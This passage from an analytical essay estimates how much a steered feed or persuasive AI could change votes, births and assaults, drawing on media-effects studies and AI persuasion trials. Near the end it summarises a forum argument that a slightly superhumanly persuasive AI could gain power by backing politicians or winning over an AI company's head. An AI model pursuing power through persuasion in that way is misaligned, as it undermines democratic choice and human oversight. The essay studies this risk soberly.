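| Votes | Fox News, 2000 | 0.15–0.2 pp to the Republicans |
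| Votes | Berlusconi's channels, 1994 | 1.5 pp to his party |
| Votes | NTV, Russia, 1999 | 8.9 pp away from the government party |

The iPhone figure is the 2.1 to 3.2 births per 1,000 women that Myers and Hooper attribute to the phone, divided by a starting rate of about 69. The Rwandan figure is the percentage increase in perpetrators over the number there would have been without the station, calculated from the 9.9% of perpetrators that Yanagizawa-Drott attributed to it.

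For a rich country with many channels and no organised violence, these cases suggest that a system as absorbing as television or the smartphone would lower births by 3 to 5% and reduce assaults by up to 5% on the evenings when most people use it. It might also shift votes by 0.2 to 1.5 points, possibly in a direction nobody chose. But most people in rich countries have had feeds for a decade, so much of this has probably happened already. A better feed that replaces an hour of TikTok does not keep people at home who would otherwise go out. To have a similar effect again, a new service would have to replace time that people now spend with friends or partners, or in bars.

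### Counting the forgetting only once

The estimates based on a channel's arrival already account for its effect fading over time. By November 2000, some Fox News viewers had been watching for four years. They had seen thousands of items and forgotten most of them, and their votes reflected whatever remained. About 14% of a chatbot's effect remains after ten months, but multiplying the Fox News effect by that percentage would count the forgetting twice and reduce the estimate from 0.7 points to 0.1.

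The same applies to Globo. La Ferrara and her colleagues measured births in years when an area already had the signal, and new episodes each evening made up for the fading influence of earlier ones. Persistence belongs in the calculation only when the starting figure is the effect of a single exposure measured soon afterwards, as in most AI trials, or when the question is what happens after the channel goes off air.

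### Votes under a steered feed

For a feed, the shift in votes is roughly

shift = R × D × E × K × (1 + s)

- R is reach. One large company's apps might reach half of all voters, so R is 0.5.
- D is the number of doses a week, which depends on the share of viewing the owner steers. In the previous section's example, one company holds half of a user's social media time and steers 4% of it. That gives the user about 15 minutes of the message a week, roughly the length of one conversation in the 2026 AI trials. D is therefore 1.
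- E is the effect of one dose in ordinary life. AI conversations favouring a candidate moved people by 2 to 3 points straight afterwards. If 14% of that survives outside a survey, the median guess of the experts whom Chen and colleagues asked, 0.35 points are left.
- K is persistence, expressed as the number of weekly doses in force at once. If a third of an effect is left after a month, about 77% survives each week, and the repeated-dose formula gives a K of 4.4.
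- s is spillover. It is zero here, on the assumption that opponents' replies cancel whatever users pass on to friends.

In the low case, where an owner steers one feed among many rivals, the result is 0.5 × 1 × 0.35 × 4.4, or about 0.8 percentage points (pp).

Research on Fox News provides a separate check. Martin and Yurukoglu estimate a shift of 7 points for an extra hour of viewing a week. At that rate, an extra fifteen minutes would add 1.75 points, and at 50% reach the national shift would be 0.9 points. The agreement is partly luck, because the plausible range for the Fox News figure is very wide. That figure comes from years of viewing, so it needs no allowance for persistence.

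The middle case is a near-monopoly like that of Globo, the network that La Ferrara and colleagues describe as having an effective monopoly on making novelas. If one owner controlled all the social media in a country, reached 80% of voters and still steered 4% of viewing, users would get 30 minutes of the message a week. The shift would be 0.8 × 2 × 0.35 × 4.4, or about 2.5 points, which is above the Italian figure and far below the Russian one.

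The high case assumes that AI's immediate effect on policy opinions never fades. Hackenburg and colleagues measured that effect at 13.9 points in the first two experiments of the 2026 contest between AI and human persuaders. If it reached 80% of people, the population would shift by 11 points. Treating points of agreement as percentages of people who change their vote is generous, though Chen and colleagues found that a single conversation raised the share of people supporting lower college fees by about 13 percentage points. If spillover added half as much again, as Yanagizawa-Drott's estimates imply for Rwanda, the shift would be 17 points.

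An upper limit of 11 to 17 points is close to the shift that a single owner of all three American cable news channels could have produced in 2008 under Martin and Yurukoglu's model, in which the results for the two most extreme slants differed by 28.9 points. This limit applies better to an unfamiliar policy question than to a choice between two known parties. To reach it in a presidential race, an AI would have to be about five times as persuasive as the AIs that argued for a candidate, and the effect would have to last.

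### Births under a steered feed

The Burkina Faso radio campaign gives the best starting figure for births, because it was deliberate. Glennerster and colleagues project that a national campaign would reduce births there by about 1.5%, or 1.7% among women who listened. In the low case, at 50% reach, births would fall by 0.8%.

This estimate is probably too high for a rich country, where far fewer women who want to avoid pregnancy lack contraception. However, the trial's survey pointed to a larger fall than the projection.

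The middle case is Globo's 5%. Treating this figure as the effect of steering assumes that the stories caused the whole effect and that an owner could have chosen them on purpose. If half of the effect came from time spent watching, steering would account for about 2.5%.

In the high case, AI persuades 13.9% of the women it reaches not to have a baby they would otherwise have had, and births fall by 11%. The same figure gives an implausible result for raising births, because it measures opinion, not behaviour. In the United States, about 54 women in 1,000 have a baby each year. If AI reached 80% of the other 946 and persuaded 13.9% of those to have one, the birth rate would triple within a year. A more cautious guess for raising births takes the low case, 0.8%, as a maximum, because no study has found any medium that raised births.

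### Violence under a steered feed

The effect on violence is the hardest of the three to estimate, because no trial of a feed has measured it. Evidence from films suggests that an owner might deliberately lower evening assaults by about 1% by drawing a million people away from riskier ways of spending the evening, as a strongly violent film did. An owner with a near-monopoly could stage events on the scale of the biggest film weekends, which coincided with a fall of about 5%. Both figures assume that users stay at home to watch.

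The high case again uses AI's immediate effect. If AI reached 80% of would-be attackers and dissuaded 13.9% of those, assaults would fall by 11%.

At 80% reach, the estimate for villages with full reception of RTLM implies about 52% more perpetrators, but only in a country where an organised campaign of killing has already begun. There is no comparable figure for an owner who wanted to increase violence in a peaceful country.

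The table gives the results for a peaceful country with no spillover.

| Outcome | One steered feed among many | A steered near-monopoly | AI's immediate effect, never fading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Births | 0.8% fewer | 5% fewer | 11% fewer |
| Evening assaults | 1% fewer | 5% fewer | 11% fewer |
| Votes | 0.8 pp | 2.5 pp | 11 pp |

Steering one feed among many would change births less than the arrival of television or the smartphone did. An owner who raised births by the full 0.8% would offset only a fraction of the 3 to 5% by which smartphones may have reduced them. Steering could shift votes more than the arrival of a new channel, because it can favour one side and concentrate on the weeks before a vote. Channels that entered crowded markets at first shifted elections by a fraction of a point.

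### Which inputs move the result most

The next table changes one input at a time in the low case for votes, which comes to 0.8 points.

| Input | Value used | Range tried | Resulting shift (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of a survey effect that survives in ordinary life | 14% | 1–60% | 0.1–3.3 |
| Weekly doses in force at once | 4.4 | 1.4–26 | 0.2–4.6 |
| Share of viewing steered | 4% | 1–20% | 0.2–3.9 |
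| Immediate effect of one conversation | 2.5 points | 2–13.9 points | 0.6–4.3 |
| Reach | 50% | 20–80% | 0.3–1.2 |
| Gain from tailoring the message | None | 5–70% | 0.8–1.3 |
| Spillover | None | 0–50% | 0.8–1.2 |

The first input is the weakest number in the calculation. It comes from a survey of 12 experts, yet it changes the answer by a factor of about 60. The experts were also judging advertisements, which might keep less of their effect than a clip from a creator someone has followed for a year.

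The low estimate for persistence, 1.4, assumes that effects halve every four days, as those of presidential advertisements did, and the high estimate assumes that nothing fades for six months. In *Dynamic Persuasion*, Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) found that the effect of one short article or video clip can last up to a week. They also calculated that an experiment would need an unrealistic number of people to detect the effects of several doses adding up. Fading also affects the high case, so the 1.9 points that remained ten months after the AI conversations would be a national shift of 1.5 points at 80% reach, instead of 11.

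Personalizing the message makes little difference. Giving a chatbot facts about its reader added about 5% to its effect, which would leave the low case at 0.8 points. Even the best result for tailored advertisements, a 70% gain, would raise it only to 1.3 points. Personalization matters more for the third row, because it gives the owner more viewing time to fill.

Ben Tappin, who has worked on several of the AI trials, argues in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* that the most widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, while the most persuasive messages are rarely even tens of times more persuasive than average ones. Most campaigners have little control over exposure, but the owner of a feed can increase it by changing one number in the ranking formula, up to the point where users notice or leave. Each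 extra minute of a message also has less effect than the last. The 3.9-point estimate for a feed that steers 20% of viewing ignores both limits.

### The effect that comparisons between places cannot see

Difference-in-differences estimates leave out any effect that the two groups of places share. Suppose, as an invented example, that a network lowers births by 8% in areas with its signal and by 3% elsewhere, because magazines copy its stars and viewers talk to relatives in other towns. The estimated effect would be 5 percentage points. If a medium lowered births by 20% everywhere at once, the estimate would be zero.

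Android phones reached the comparison counties before the study period of Myers and Hooper's iPhone paper ended. AT&T also bought several smaller networks between 2007 and 2010, so some counties they count as covered had the iPhone for only part of the period. Both the Android phones and the partial coverage make the measured effect smaller.

In the theory of Hudson and Moscoso Boedo, where teenagers move online together, the shared effect is most of the story. Each teenager goes online if

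θ ≤ β − p − α + (δ + α)m

In this formula, θ is the teenager's taste for meeting in person, β is the basic usefulness of a phone, p is its price, and m is the share of other teenagers already online. The pull from friends who are out has strength α, and the pull from friends who are online has strength δ. When these pulls are strong compared with the differences in taste between teenagers, a small fall in price can tip the whole group into going online.

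The two economists illustrate this with α = 1, β = 1.5, δ = 2 and tastes that follow a bell-shaped curve. If the curve is centred on zero, about 11% of teenagers are online when the price is just above 1.46. When the price drops just below that, the only stable outcome has more than 99% online. Real teenagers shifted less, since their in-person socialising fell by only about half. But if friendship networks cross county lines, counties would tip at about the same time, and comparing them would capture only the small differences in timing.

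The paper claims that the decline in teenage births about doubled its pace after 2007, which gives a rough upper limit on the shared effect. American teenage births fell by 71% between 2007 and 2024, or about 7% a year. At half that pace they would have fallen by about 46%. If phones caused all of the acceleration, teenage births in 2024 were also about 46% lower than they would otherwise have been. The comparison between counties gave 4.5 to 8.0% for 2008 to 2011.

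This large figure applies only to the young. Across the 128 countries, births to women aged 25 and over, who make up about 80% of women of reproductive age, showed no break in the typical country once Hudson and Moscoso Boedo had removed each country's overall birth trend. Removing that trend also removes any effect that reached all ages, so older women may still have been affected. Teenage births in Australia broke from their trend without a recession, which is evidence against the financial crisis as the cause.

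The American birth rate for women of all ages fell 22% between 2007 and 2024, which is the most that the existence of phones and feeds could have lowered it. Their true effect is probably well below 22%, which is about five times the estimate from comparing counties. Phillip Levine, who co-wrote the research on *16 and Pregnant*, described the iPhone as one example of the social influences behind the decline, according to Axios' *The iPhone lowered the birth rate, new paper finds* (2026).

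### A lifetime of viewing, and better AI

No study follows people who have had one kind of feed from childhood to old age. The closest is the Italian work on Berlusconi's channels. If the true effect on people who had early access as children was about 4 points, half the survey estimate, the national shift would have been about 4 points instead of 1.5 had every voter grown up with the channels.

AI is also becoming more persuasive. Bengio and colleagues report a gain of about 1.8 points for each tenfold increase in training computing power. At that rate, two more tenfold increases would raise the 13.9 points to about 17.5, a quarter more. Hackenburg and colleagues found larger gains from later training and better prompts, so AI's persuasiveness could rise faster than this.

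Bengio and colleagues also list a trial with 2,190 people in which a short conversation with an AI lowered belief in conspiracy theories by 16.5 points, and the effect persisted two months later. This is the best precedent for a high case in which the effect does not decay. The trial dealt with false beliefs that facts could correct, and an owner could use the same method to correct a false fear about contraception, but it is less useful for making someone want a third child.

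### Why the limits may be too high

Journals' preference for clear results could also inflate the arrival estimates. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a channel really shifts votes by 0.3 points and each study's estimate has a standard error of 0.3, so it typically misses by about that much. A study finds a statistically significant gain only if its estimate happens to exceed 0.59. If journals publish only those studies, the average published estimate is about 0.75, two and a half times the true shift.

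Nobody has measured how much this inflates the arrival studies' results, but the estimates for Globo, *16 and Pregnant* and Fox News all shrank when researchers revised them.

The largest effects also come from places where people had few other media sources, such as Russia in 1999 and Rwanda in 1994. Globo probably faced little competition from print, since more than half of Brazilian 15-year-olds were functionally illiterate in the early 1990s, according to Salon's *Soap opera social engineering* (2008). Fox News had less effect where cable systems carried more channels. The middle cases therefore describe countries with few competing sources, which are now rare outside authoritarian states.

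Laboratory effects on opinion may shrink outside the lab for similar reasons. Bengio and colleagues point out that changing one's mind, and being wrong, have greater consequences in real life than in a survey. They add that people who hear several competing views may be influenced less by any one of them.

### Whether persuasion has a ceiling

The high cases assume that the effects of AI persuasion will last longer than in almost any trial so far, and researchers disagree about how much larger those effects could become. Brendan Nyhan, Jennifer Pan, Alexandra Siegel and Yamil Velez are sceptical in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026). They expect that most people will keep seeing little political news and that lasting changes in public opinion will remain difficult to achieve at scale. They worry more about governments building their preferred account of events into AI models. An earlier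 commentary, *Misinformation reloaded?*, likewise called fears about generative AI and misinformation overblown.

By contrast, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in 2023 that he expected AI to be capable of superhuman persuasion well before it had superhuman general intelligence. In the newsletter *Import AI 462*, Clark (2026) took the results of the 2026 contest to mean that if AI can out-persuade people, those who control it can change society.

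In text conversations, Altman's prediction has come true. Even the most persuasive of the 275 people who tried to change someone's mind in the first two experiments had an estimated effect 4 points smaller than the AI's average. But the same research supports the sceptics' claim, which is about lasting change across a population, since about 85% of the AI's effect had gone after ten months. An AI could therefore be more persuasive than people in a 14-minute conversation and still shift an election only slightly.

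If the number of claims explains AI's lead, reading speed also suggests a limit to it. On that assumption, going from 12 claims to 37 added 4.2 points, and tripling the number again, to about 110, should add about 4 more. Even at the slowed AI's shorter length per claim, 110 claims take about 3,200 words. Reading those in 14 minutes means about 230 words a minute, which is close to an adult's ordinary reading speed and leaves no time to type a reply. This route would therefore reach its limit at about 18 points. Other routes, such as a trusted character who talks with someone every day for years, have no such obvious limit, and nobody has tested them for that long.

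The forum post *slightly super persuasion will do* argues that an AI only slightly more persuasive than people could gain power by backing a range of ambitious politicians or winning over the head of an AI company, so mass opinion is the wrong place to look. The post also reports a friend's objection that the world, unlike software, adapts to new tricks, and that rivals push back. The arithmetic above does not cover this argument, because it adds up small changes in millions of people and would miss a large change in one person who commands an army or owns a feed.

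None of these writers estimates how large the shift in a population could be. Bengio and colleagues say only that the risk could rise sharply, through training and users' dependence on AI, or level off because of real-world complications. After their first experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues raised two similar possibilities, near-term gains and hard psychological limits.

The two sides would learn most from a trial that repeated the conversations over time, as Hackenburg and colleagues propose. Baum and colleagues found such a test impractical for short clips because each clip's effect is so small. The number of participants a trial needs falls with the square of the effect, so a message with ten times the effect needs about a hundredth as many. With an effect of 13.9 points per conversation, a trial of a few thousand people who talk with an AI every week for a year could show whether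 the effect builds up or fades between conversations.
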